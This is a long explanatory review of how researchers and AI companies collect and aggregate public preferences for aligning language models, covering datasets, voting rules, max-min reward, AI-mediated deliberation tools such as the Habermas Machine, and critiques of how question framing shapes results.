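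Developers usually obtain candidate responses for training by sampling from a model several times at random. Zhang and colleagues found that a set of four responses produced this way included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average, and one reflecting survival values 30% of the time. When they asked a model to write all four at once and make them "represent diverse values", without saying which values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. With PRISM's original responses, which were sampled at random from 21 models, four common methods of steering or training a model were poor at moving it towards any of the four kinds of value. All four methods did much better with the more varied sets, which came from a single model.

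Meta used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. An earlier release had about 200,000 comparisons from more than 3,000 annotators, according to the dataset's page, *Community Alignment*. For over 2,500 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so researchers can see how opinions divided and test different rules for combining them. Annotators explained about 44% of their judgements in writing. They gave their feedback individually, without discussion. The range of choices still depends on what a language model produces when asked for diverse values, so a view that is rare in its training data could easily be missing.

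### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's published set of rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the Spec with the preferences of about 1,000 recruited participants living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the US. All of them could read English, though they could write in their own language. They did not read the Spec. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects, ranked four responses to each and explained the ranking. Three of the responses represented different opinions about the best answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

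OpenAI then had another of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Some of the agreement may have little to do with the Spec because, as OpenAI points out, the Spec leaves a lot open to interpretation and the model had already learned from data about human preferences. An average of 80% is also compatible with a minority who disagreed much more often.

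Where the two rankings differed most, OpenAI looked for changes to the Spec that would bring them closer. In one procedure, a model proposed changes and kept those that improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read people's answers and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. Staff then reviewed the proposals internally, also considering safety policy, changes already under way, and risks that the survey could not measure. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

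LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, describes the outcome. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content on any topic for "an unspecified or broad audience". It rejected a proposal to allow more political content tailored to particular people, citing the risk of large-scale individual targeting, even though many participants supported it. Participants also favoured allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed that change to do more research and product work first.

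OpenAI had reasons for overruling participants on tailored political content. Someone ranking four answers to one prompt has no reason to think about what happens when millions of people request such content, and OpenAI says its participants judged responses without weighing trade-offs of this kind. But the company chose a design that prevented them from doing so. It could have used a group discussion to explain the risk of mass persuasion and find out whether participants still wanted the change. OpenAI says it needs methods with more context and more time for deliberation. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the forms of public feedback in which the company is investing.

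A later publication from the same survey shows how summarising removed disagreement. Participants had also rated criteria for a good response from −10 to 10 and could write their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released about 15,000 of these criteria for 986 prompts in *CoVal*. The full version keeps conflicting criteria, while the condensed version keeps at most four per prompt, chosen for high ratings and compatibility with each other.

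One prompt in the dataset asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion requires the model to stick to economic advantages and add no moral or religious commentary unless the user asks. Others require it to explain the relevant Islamic context and assess the effects on gender equality. The condensed version requires the model to mention gender equality but drops the Islamic context and the instruction to leave out commentary. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the condensed version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among the participants.

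Even the full version has to weight criteria to produce a score, which it does by multiplying each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion with 16 raters therefore counts twice as much as one with the same rating from its author alone. Participants did not see the criteria that others wrote, so an unusual concern could not gain support.

In tests on new responses, the scores correctly predicted an individual rater's preference between two responses a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, matching it on about 75% of pairs.

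### How raters, scales and disagreement change a model

These projects show that people rate responses differently, but those differences need not carry over to the trained model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested whether they do in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender on five-point scales for toxicity, helpfulness, emotional awareness, sensitivity and stereotyping. The responses came from a model without safety training, so that some would be offensive. At least two people rated each response, and they disagreed in about 85% of cases.

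By the study's estimates, men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as roughly 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than white participants did. The researchers then fine-tuned seven models on ratings from one group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than models trained on men's, by 3.5 points on a 100-point scale. Training on liberal instead of conservative ratings raised emotional awareness by 4.9 points, and training on white instead of Black participants' ratings raised it by 4.6. This is probably because ratings from the groups that judged the original responses more leniently changed the model less.

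The technical choices mattered more. With the full five-point scale, training reduced toxicity by 24.2 points compared with an untrained control. When the researchers reduced the same ratings to a choice between agree and disagree, the reduction was 19.8. They also compared five ways of treating disagreement among raters:

| Treatment of the ratings | Reduction in toxicity (points) |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 24.2 |
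| Average the ratings for each response | 22.9 |
| Take the majority rating | 15.8 |
| Take the first rater's rating | 14.6 |
| Keep only responses with unanimous ratings | 3.9 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that inclusive methods make models safer. The table only partly supports this. Raters were unanimous on about 15% of responses, so training only on unanimous responses also discarded most of the data. Averaging erases disagreement just as a majority vote does, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. The benefit may come from using everyone's rating, including how strongly they felt, rather than from preserving disagreement. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to judge toxicity, and a less toxic model does not necessarily represent minorities better.

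The study also found a great deal of disagreement within demographic groups. On a standard measure of agreement about toxicity, where 1 means that raters always agree and 0 means that agreement is no better than chance, every group, including women and conservatives, scored between 0.33 and 0.44. A separate reward model for each group would therefore still have to pool people who want different things.

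### Alternatives to plain pooling

Developers could use a different voting rule. In the example with three responses, a rule that picks the response that beats each of the others in a majority vote would choose A. Kirk and colleagues ranked the models in PRISM with a method related to PageRank, the procedure behind Google's early search results. In this method, an imaginary walker moves from response to response and tends to step towards the one that more people prefer. In the method's simplest form, the walker would spend 46% of the time at B, 43% at A and 11% at C, so B would narrowly win again. Each rule reflects a different idea of a fair compromise, and no amount of data can show which idea is right.

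Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each response a spread of scores instead of a single one. In one version, a response has an average score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability that someone prefers A to B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large $\sigma$ warns the developers that something they have not recorded affects people's choices. The researchers tried the method on a dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and the other half about harmlessness, without telling the software which were which. The responses themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the first half and 77% for the second, but only 53% for the two combined. The method had detected the conflict, though it can't identify who is on which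 side.

Developers can then judge a response by the bottom of its range, which favours responses that nobody would rate very badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time, while a version of their model that judged responses in this cautious way did so 13% of the time. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only slightly, from 68% to 66%. However, the conflict in this test was between two sets of instructions, and conflicts between groups of people may be harder to resolve with so little loss of accuracy.

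Max-min reward applies the same caution to groups. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a version for language models in 2024 under the name MaxMin-RLHF. With a separate reward model $R_g$ for each group $g$, the developers look for the response $x$ that does best by whichever group likes it least:

$$\max_x\,\min_g R_g(x)$$

The rule guarantees that no other available response would give the worst-off group a higher score. In the Pell Grant example, the chosen response would include the information as long as missing out on the grant is worse for poorer students than reading about it is for richer ones.

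The guarantee can greatly lower the average score. Suppose that 97% of users would score response X at 9 and response Y at 4, while the remaining 3% would score X at 3 and Y at 4. Max-min picks Y, because its lowest score is 4 and X's is 3. The average score drops from 8.8 to 4 so that 3% of users can gain one point. Siththaranjan and colleagues similarly warn that it could be quite dangerous to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences.

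Bradley-Terry scores also create a technical obstacle because they have no natural zero. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to both of the small group's scores, which makes them 8 and 9, changes no prediction about what its members would choose. But X's lowest score is now 8 and Y's is still 4, so max-min picks X. Before asking which group is worst off, the developers have to put the groups on a common scale, for example by measuring each group's gain over an existing model. Choosing that scale is a judgement about fairness that comparisons alone can't settle.

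Like the group-aware consensus score in Polis, max-min protects only the groups that someone has identified. A less extreme option is to give some groups more weight in an average. Bachmann and colleagues expect the right weights to vary between stages of development and want the public to set them, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advisers. Without such a body, the developers would decide how much weight each group gets.

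### Do dissenters have a reason to accept the result?

Even when developers have chosen a rule and applied it correctly, the model may disagree with a user on a moral question she cares about. Schuster and Kilov object that crowdsourced moral judgement gives her no good reason to accept what the model does. They raise the same objection to reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI.

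One possible reason for a dissenter to accept the majority's view is that a large crowd is more likely to be right than she is. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) discusses the best-known argument for this, Condorcet's jury theorem. If 1,001 people vote independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time. But if each has a 45% chance, the majority will almost always be wrong. The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists, and many people want public input because they are unsure whether moral questions have one. The Bradley-Terry model similarly treats disagreement as error around a single true score. The dissenter can reply that she and the majority value different things.

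Another possible reason is political. People often accept laws they voted against because they had a fair say in making them. According to Steingrüber and Baum, Schuster and Kilov argue that the current methods do not give people a fair say, because none of them is a democratic procedure.

Steingrüber and Baum think the objection rests on a misunderstanding. They separate the question of which norms an AI system should follow from the technical problem of getting it to follow them. Crowdsourcing, human feedback and constitutional AI address the technical problem, so they were never democratic procedures. The training would work the same way whether experts wrote the constitution or everyone affected voted on it. Whether the dissenter has a reason to accept the result would depend on how people chose the norms.

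The reply is right that nobody should call a system democratic just because many people rated its responses. But the dissenter still needs a reason to accept the process that did choose the norms, and the reply offers little. In OpenAI's survey, that process was the company's internal review, with the participants as advisers. The two problems are also harder to separate than the reply suggests. Developers who fit a Bradley-Terry model to pooled comparisons have adopted the Borda count, even if unintentionally, and in the example with three responses that rule decides between A and B. The 60% who prefer A could fairly ask for a better reason to use it than that it is the standard training method.

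## Interviews, dialogues and AI-written group statements

A rating shows which response someone prefers but not why. Some of the surveys also asked for reasons, but participants did not see what others had written. Other methods start with the reasons. People explain their views in an interview or a short text, and a language model condenses their explanations into a value, a policy clause or a statement on behalf of the group, which participants then judge. This keeps information that a rating omits, but the result depends more on how the software interprets what people meant.

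### Moral Graph Elicitation

The statements that people submitted to Collective Constitutional AI included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) doubt that two people who vote for such a statement share a value. Their own method, Moral Graph Elicitation, defines a value more narrowly, as a set of criteria that someone attends to when making a choice and that matter to them beyond their usefulness for that choice. For example, a person picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion counts as part of a value.

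The researchers tried the method with a sample of 500 Americans that matched the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do, a parent asks about a son who refuses to do his homework, or a user asks about the weapons used by the rioters of 6 January 2021. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what a system like ChatGPT should consider when it replies.

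If someone answered with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked what good it was meant to protect, when the person had last acted on it, or whom they admired for living that way. It used the answers to write a "values card" with a title, a summary and a list of things to pay attention to, which the participant could edit. Almost all participants (97%) got as far as a card. The format separates ideas that share a name. For example, Klingefjord and colleagues show three different cards for honesty, which are about matching claims to the evidence, preventing misunderstandings, and speaking in line with one's authentic self.

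GPT-4 then grouped cards that might be better and worse versions of the same concern, and wrote short stories in which someone moves from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. The researchers defined a new value as wiser in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one, either because the new value makes clear what mattered about the old one or because it balances the old one against other concerns. Where a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, the software drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. One arrow leads from listing diverse viewpoints for users to helping them articulate their own understanding.

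To find the leading value in each context, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, which counts indirect support as well as direct votes. If some people judge value A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, the votes for A also help D. The researchers compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and then following the chain of referrals. They hope it brings expert values to the top without anyone having to name the experts. Their evidence comes from 60 conversations with participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in those conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank order as more votes came in, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. However, it appeared in only 22% of the conversations, or about 13, and the researchers report the pattern for just one value on one question.

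After seeing their value beside one that others judged wiser and one judged less wise, 89% of participants thought its position was fair. The researchers also ran two Polis votes with equivalent samples, and their method scored higher on every question they asked about legitimacy. They had not yet trained a model on the graph, so these are opinions about the process, not about a chatbot's behaviour.

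The interview removes a good deal of disagreement. Klingefjord and colleagues class "Abortion is murder" as ideological, because it aims to justify one political arrangement over another, and the chatbot looks for something more personal behind it. One criterion they place on the conservative side is helping the girl find wiser, more experienced people in her life. A supporter of abortion rights could probably accept that too, but it leaves out the original claim that abortion wrongs somebody. Participants who started with ideological messages were as likely as the others to say that their values expressed what they cared about. They may well have recognised themselves in the card and still held their original claims.

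Other conflicts do not appear in the finished graph. If two values conflict and no third value balances them, the graph gives no recommendation and leaves the choice to the model. This happened about 4% of the time. The researchers also ignored the arrows in the graph's only loop, where judgements about which value was wiser went round in a circle. They expect loops on questions that are really about who holds power, and suggest that such questions may need separate models or a vote.

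There was only one small loop among the 100 arrows, but this may overstate how much people agreed, because GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. A skilful story about the opposite change might also have won a majority. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people.

### Collective dialogues on Remesh

Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, tested a process for developing policies that an AI company could adopt. The test policies covered medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Participants met on Remesh, an online platform where a moderator can put open questions to hundreds of people at once. They read background material, answered the questions in their own words, then voted on other people's answers and chose between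 pairs of them. In a live session, they also saw how many others agreed with their answer and a selection of answers representing the range of views. As on Polis, participants could not reply to one another.

If 250 people answer one question, a complete table of who agrees with which answer has about 62,000 cells. A whole run of the process collected nearly 100,000 votes from more than 1,500 people across many questions. Most of each question's table is therefore empty, and Remesh fills it with predictions. Its software combines a language model, which uses the meaning of the answers, with a statistical model of voting patterns. Polis fills its gaps with the average vote on a statement, so the Remesh method should do better for people whose views are unusual but follow a pattern.

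The researchers used the completed table to calculate what share of each demographic group agreed with each answer, then ranked each answer by its lowest share in any group. This is the same max-min rule, applied to shares of agreement instead of reward scores.

Each answer is scored by its support in the group that agrees with it least, which Konya and colleagues call bridging. If 95% of Democrats, 90% of independents and 50% of Republicans agree with one answer, and 70%, 68% and 65% agree with another, the second ranks higher, at 0.65 against 0.50, although fewer people agree with it overall. The groups were based on age, gender, religion, race and political party, so the score can protect people who do not vote as a block, as long as the organisers have listed their group. For small groups, this protection depends on how accurately their support is predicted. A group that makes up 5% of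 a 250-person dialogue has 12 or 13 members, few of whom will have voted on any particular answer, and an error in its estimated support can decide the ranking.

GPT-4 then summarised the top answers and turned them into policy clauses. For each clause, it picked the answer that best justified it and rated how strongly the clause followed from that answer. The software multiplied this rating by the answer's bridging score. A clause about reputable medical sources, for example, received 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The facilitators chose between 7 and 15 clauses from a ranked list of 30 to 40. Experts recruited through the facilitators' personal networks suggested improvements. Doctors, for example, found "trusted sources" too vague and supplied a ranking of sources that starts with medical societies' guidelines. A second dialogue collected the public's objections to the revised text, and about 1,000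 new participants voted on the final version.

Each run took two weeks and cost about $10,000. Overall support was 75% for the policy on medical advice, 78% for the one on vaccines and 81% for the one on wars. Support for each policy was at least 70% in every demographic group. These figures are high for a subject as divisive as vaccines, and some of the clauses are quite specific. One requires the model to prefer medical journals to pharmaceutical companies when they contradict each other. But participants voted on a finished text with no alternative version, and the process had already removed ideas that any large group disliked.

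Konya and colleagues also looked for signs that people had deliberated. Before and after the first two dialogues, they asked participants whether the public had useful insights into how AI should answer difficult questions, and the share who said yes rose every time. This shows that participants thought better of public input, but not that they changed their minds about vaccines. The researchers acknowledge how much discretion the facilitators have, since they decide what participants read, which questions to ask them and which clauses to keep.

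### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes a statement for a small group and then revises it in response to the group's objections. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the UK and published the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

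About five people each privately write a short opinion, on average 65 words long, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model uses the opinions to write many candidate statements, for example 32. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the top statements, which the participants then rank themselves. They write criticisms of the winner, and the first model writes new candidates that take the criticisms into account. The group ranks again, then chooses between the first winner and the revised one. A round takes about 15 minutes. Participants never see each other's opinions, only the statements.

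The voting rule prevents near-copies of a statement from splitting its support. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay about the system, gives the example of the Schulze method, which compares candidate statements two at a time and, if the majorities form a cycle, lets the stronger ones override the weakest. According to the essay, the simulated election did more than any other component to produce statements that people endorsed. But the election is fair only if the predictions are equally accurate for everyone. Language models may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, and the essay suggests showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them.

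Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in groups of six, where one participant was trained to write group statements and could earn a bonus for each one the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, and neither they nor the machine received criticism. According to a summary printed with the article, outside judges rated the machine's statements higher for fairness, but the article itself reports no significant difference in whether the statements were fair summaries or included the minority's view. Criticism clearly improved the machine's statements. People preferred the revised statement to the first one about two times in three, and in a further experiment, revisions based on the criticism did better than new statements written without it.

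The discussions also brought people's opinions closer together. The share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first of three main experiments, and the other two showed similar shifts. Agreement did not increase in groups that read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator. Tessler and colleagues call this an unmediated exchange of views, but the participants could not reply to each other, so it provides little evidence about ordinary discussion.

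Did minority views carry any weight? To find out, the researchers converted each opinion and each group statement into a long list of numbers representing its meaning. They then found the direction in this space that separates agreement with a proposal from disagreement. If $s_{\text{min}}$ and $s_{\text{maj}}$ are the average positions of the minority and the majority along that line, the position of the group statement is

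$$s_{\text{group}}=w\,s_{\text{min}}+(1-w)\,s_{\text{maj}}$$

and $w$ is the minority's weight. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight in the first statements was 0.29, exactly in proportion, and in the revised statements it rose to 0.36. The researchers infer that the first statement appealed to the majority, that the minority objected, and that the revision moved towards them.

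This is good evidence that the machine does not simply write down what most people think. But the evidence comes from measuring the tone of a text on one axis, which explained only about 41% of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed with a proposal. A statement can move towards the minority by describing the minority's concerns at greater length while still recommending what the majority wants. People's own positions also moved towards the majority on average. The majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, and the minority grew in 20 to 26%.

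A minority in these tests also means the one or two people out of five who disagree on a particular question. If a community makes up 3% of the population and organisers form groups of five at random, 86% of the groups will have no member of that community, and fewer than 1% will have two or more. A member who does take part will therefore nearly always have nobody else from the community in the group to confirm or correct their account of its concerns.

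Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who spent three one-hour sessions on nine contested questions. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them. Support for reducing the prison population, for instance, rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that a slant in the machine's statements caused the shifts, although a sample of this size could miss a modest effect. The sessions did not include the expert evidence that a citizens' assembly normally hears.

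### Generative social choice

In generative social choice, the method of Fish and colleagues, people write their opinions, one model writes statements, and another predicts how highly each person would rate them, as in the Habermas Machine. But generative social choice returns several statements and uses a different rule to choose them. With $n$ participants and room for $k$ statements, each statement should represent about $n/k$ people.

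With 100 participants and five statements, the software scores each possible statement by the lowest rating its 20 strongest supporters would give it, and looks for the statement with the highest score. It assigns those 20 people to that statement, sets them aside and repeats the search with the remaining 80. After five rounds, everyone has a statement. If 60 of the 100 share one outlook, they will receive about three of the five statements, and a group of 20 with a very different outlook will receive one, however much everyone else dislikes it.

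Fish and colleagues prove that this procedure never leaves out a statement that a group of 20 people would all rate at or above some level while each rates their assigned statement below that level. The proof assumes that the first model finds the best available statement and that the second predicts ratings correctly. Real language models will do neither perfectly, so the guarantee is approximate in practice.

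Unlike Polis or Remesh, the method does not require a statement to win support in every group, so the slate can include a sharp minority view without softening it. But a community of 3% would need a slate of more than 30 statements to be guaranteed its own. With only five, the software assigns its members to any statement with room, which may be one they only tolerate. The five statements may also call for five different responses to the same request, leaving the developers to decide what the AI system should do.

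### Agents that deliberate for people

In all these methods, people have to write or vote each time the organisers want their opinion. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested whether AI agents could stand in for them. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, had an agent interview each person and then argue on that person's behalf in a discussion with other agents. Another agent drafted a policy and revised it after each round.

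For most of the work they used simulated people. A language model wrote character sketches, or personas, based on the demographic make-up of the US, and then played those characters in the interviews. In 5,947 simulated deliberations, five agents divided a budget among four priorities on a topic such as AI and privacy. The researchers varied at random how each persona instructed its agent, the order in which the agents spoke, and the language model behind each of them. They measured influence by comparing the budget a persona wanted, $p$, with the group's final budget, $g$:

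$$\text{similarity}=100-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{4}|p_i-g_i|$$

If a persona wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four priorities, and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

Agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated their preferences in numbers or spoke later. Relying on structured logic rather than personal stories made no significant difference. An agent based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than agents based on the other four models, and one based on Mistral Large had less. The researchers repeated the experiment with only Google's Gemini models and reported the effect sizes. The first two rows below show the reported effects multiplied by the full range of the instructions.

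| Comparison | Gain in similarity (points) |
|---|---|
| Messages of about 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Least cooperative instruction instead of most | 3.1 |
| Preferences stated in numbers instead of words only | 2.5 |
| Speaking fifth in each round instead of first | 1.8 |

These gains look small, but so does the effect of taking part at all. A persona's preferred budget was on average 75.0% similar to its own group's result and 68.8% similar to the results of groups it had not joined, so taking part raised similarity by about 6 points. Writing at length could add more than half that amount.

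The agents used aliases and each sent one message per round, which removed the effects that status and gender often have on who speaks in human groups. Influence was still unequal, so giving everyone the same number of turns is not enough to make a shared discussion fair. Some of the advantage came from the procedure. Later speakers may have gained influence because their messages came just before the drafting agent revised the policy, and organisers could reduce that effect by rotating the order. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a fixed number of contributions to use when it likes, but have not tested this.

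Simulated personas cannot show who would benefit from these advantages in real life. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so a timid character was as likely as a confident one to have a forceful agent. This is the right way to measure an instruction's effect, but it removes any link between a person's social position and how they instruct an agent. If people with more confidence or more experience of AI give more forceful instructions, they will gain the advantage, but if everyone learns to do this, the advantages may largely cancel out. The personas also contain only what a language model can invent about people of a given description. They can't report a need that the model has never encountered, and a bad policy doesn't affect them. Anthis and colleagues say that the simulations are not meant as accurate forecasts of human behaviour.

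They then recruited 746 people, using quotas to match the US population, and had each try three processes. In one, the participant joined the discussion in person. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and joined the discussion in their place. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the policy without any discussion. Average satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 7.6 for taking part in person, 6.9 for having an agent and 6.1 for the single system. Most people preferred taking part themselves, though they did not rate that process as significantly fairer than using an agent.

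Using questionnaires completed after each process, the researchers calculate that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and taking part in person. The same calculation gives 58% when it uses participants' direct comparisons of the three. Even those who took part in person talked only to four AI agents. They split evenly when asked how an agent would compare with a discussion among people.

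Most participants felt that their agents had represented them accurately, but one complained that theirs "was steamrolled". People whose agents were less cooperative more strongly preferred being represented to speaking for themselves. Users are therefore likely to appreciate uncooperative agents, which also have extra influence over everyone else, so a company selling such agents would have a commercial reason to make them stubborn. Eighty percent of participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

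### Agreement on a text and the conflict underneath

All of these methods except generative social choice favour text that many people accept. People may accept a text because it resolves their disagreement or because it is vague enough for each side to read in its own way, and a high rating does not show which. The essay on AI mediation warns that if the Habermas Machine wrote for very large groups, optimising for endorsement might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance".

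Anthis and colleagues encountered a similar problem before they turned to budgets. In 1,000 separate deliberations, they had agents write rules for governing swarms of AI agents. All of the deliberations ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The personas gave their own group's policy an average of 4.65 out of 5 for representing their perspective, and even policies from groups they had not joined averaged 3.97. The researchers introduced the budget to force a choice, since a written policy on biological research can include both scientific freedom and tight restrictions, but a dollar spent on one can't be spent on the other. Language models playing characters may rate policies more favorably than people would, so the experiment shows that free text can hide a conflict, but not how often it does.

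The results from human participants are harder to interpret. After 60% of rounds with the Habermas Machine, people said their view had not changed, and after 67% they said the group's final statement expressed their current view better than what they had first written. People must therefore have given both answers in at least a quarter of rounds. Some of those who gave both answers had probably found a better statement of what they already thought, and others may have accepted wording that did not resolve their disagreement.

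Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions rather than a single view. People may endorse it as the outcome of a fair process without agreeing with all of it, which Tessler and colleagues call "settled disagreement". Common ground in this sense is information that everyone accepts as a starting point for later proposals. They add that a statement could set out what the group agrees on and what it still disputes, leaving the dispute to a vote or a negotiation. They regard the machine's output as a proposal that people may reject, not as binding policy.

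Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, reach a similar position from democratic theory. They argue that the people have no single will that a better instrument could measure, and that every method builds in an assumption about what makes a result representative. Bridging rests on the assumption that a statement represents the public if otherwise dissimilar people endorse it. Revel and Pénigaud compare the results of such methods to a compass, which shows a direction without fixing the route. The results can help a public understand itself, but they warn against letting the results decide anything by themselves.

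This is a convincing defence of the Habermas Machine as an aid to a citizens' assembly, whose members can go on to debate and vote. It works less well when developers turn the text into rules or training data. Once a model is trained on the text, the text affects its answers, whether or not anyone calls it binding, and a statement that the group disagrees is no guide to answering the girl who asks about an abortion. The model might set out both positions, but that is also a choice, which some participants would have opposed. Klingefjord and colleagues leave such cases to the model's discretion. Konya and colleagues concede that their process does not handle questions that must be decided without consensus, and suggest replacing the bridging score with a simple count of approvals. That would produce a decision, but by letting the larger side outvote the smaller one.

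## How a dominant framing can survive aggregation

Every method described so far combines answers to a question that somebody has already posed. The researchers behind Collective Constitutional AI, for example, asked for rules to direct a chatbot's behaviour, not for views on who should own the data behind it. If a question leaves out what matters to some people, a fairer formula for combining the answers may not bring it back. One argument for separate deliberation starts from this problem. It has four premises:

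1. The form of a question limits what people can say in reply.
2. Unless someone intervenes, the framing will be that of the organisers or the majority.
3. A combination rule scores only the answers it receives, so it cannot register a framing that nobody expressed, and a rule that rewards consensus drops statements that only a minority supports.
4. People who meet apart from the majority can develop a framing of their own.

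The conclusion is that some deliberation should take place separately. Most of the argument comes from political theory and research on public participation in science, and the evidence is much stronger for some parts than for others.

### How the form of a question limits the answers

In the 1970s, public hearings on nuclear power in Britain required certain kinds of evidence, which sidelined activist groups that wanted to argue about economics rather than safety. Moats and Ganguly, in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, use the hearings to argue that no procedure for public participation is neutral, because each suits some people and some kinds of contribution better than others. They give the case only one sentence, so it illustrates this claim but doesn't test it.

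Something similar could easily happen with AI. An illustrator who is asked which values an image generator should follow has no obvious opportunity to say that the developer should have paid for her pictures. Ubuntu-AI, one of the projects Moats and Ganguly studied, addressed payment directly. Its team worked with artists in Africa on an image generator that could trace each output to the artists whose work it drew on, so that they could receive credit and money.

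Ideas about what counts as a good reason can restrict a discussion as much as rules of evidence do. According to Scudder (2015), the political theorists Iris Marion Young and Lynn Sanders both criticised theories of deliberative democracy, arguing that a discussion that admits only rational argument favours people who already have power, including white men, and excludes groups who use emotional speech or rhetoric. Young wanted deliberation to include greeting, rhetoric and storytelling as well as argument. She described these as "ways of speaking across difference in the absence of significant shared understanding" (quoted in *Elements of communicative democracy*, a course page from Internet: Knowledge and Community).

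A discussion may also exclude certain interests. Young's *Social Difference as a Political Resource* describes a common ideal of deliberation in which citizens set aside their particular loyalties and look for what they share. Fraser (1990), in *Rethinking the Public Sphere*, objects that nobody can know in advance whether a discussion will reveal a common good or a real conflict of interests. If the rules exclude appeals to group interest, less powerful participants may never discover that the "we" of the discussion does not include them.

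These objections concern discussion and apply less directly to pooled voting. People voting on Polis don't have to speak well in front of strangers, and nobody interrupts them. But Polis collects short statements for others to agree or disagree with, a format that suits rules better than stories.

Recursive Public, a project by the British think tank Chatham House, the Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute, provides some figures on how much the question matters. One of its online consultations asked what should be "top of the agenda" as humanity develops AI, according to mySociety's *Learnings from Recursive Public* (2024). Participants from 52 countries considered this question on Polis. Of their 389 statements, 307 (79%) had the agreement of at least 70% of voters, as Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Recursive Public*, report. An international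 youth group considered a narrower question, about whether an AI system's answers on subjects such as women's rights should change with the local culture. Only 2 of its 51 statements reached the same level of agreement. (Elsewhere Devine and colleagues give the group's total as 59.)

The two groups had different members as well as different questions, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the question. A third group, in Taiwan, discussed the same narrow question as the youth group, and 43 of its 75 statements reached the 70% level. So who takes part, or which statements they happen to write, must also matter a great deal. Anthis and colleagues' simulations provide a cleaner comparison, although their agents represented invented people. The agents agreed on written policies but disagreed once they had to divide a budget.

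### Where the default framing comes from

When several teams respond to the same call for proposals, the organiser's framing can spread among them. OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme issued one such call in 2023 and gave ten teams $100,000 each to design and test a way of involving the public in decisions about AI. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries had applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The winners included the teams behind generative social choice, Moral Graph Elicitation and the collective dialogues on Remesh.

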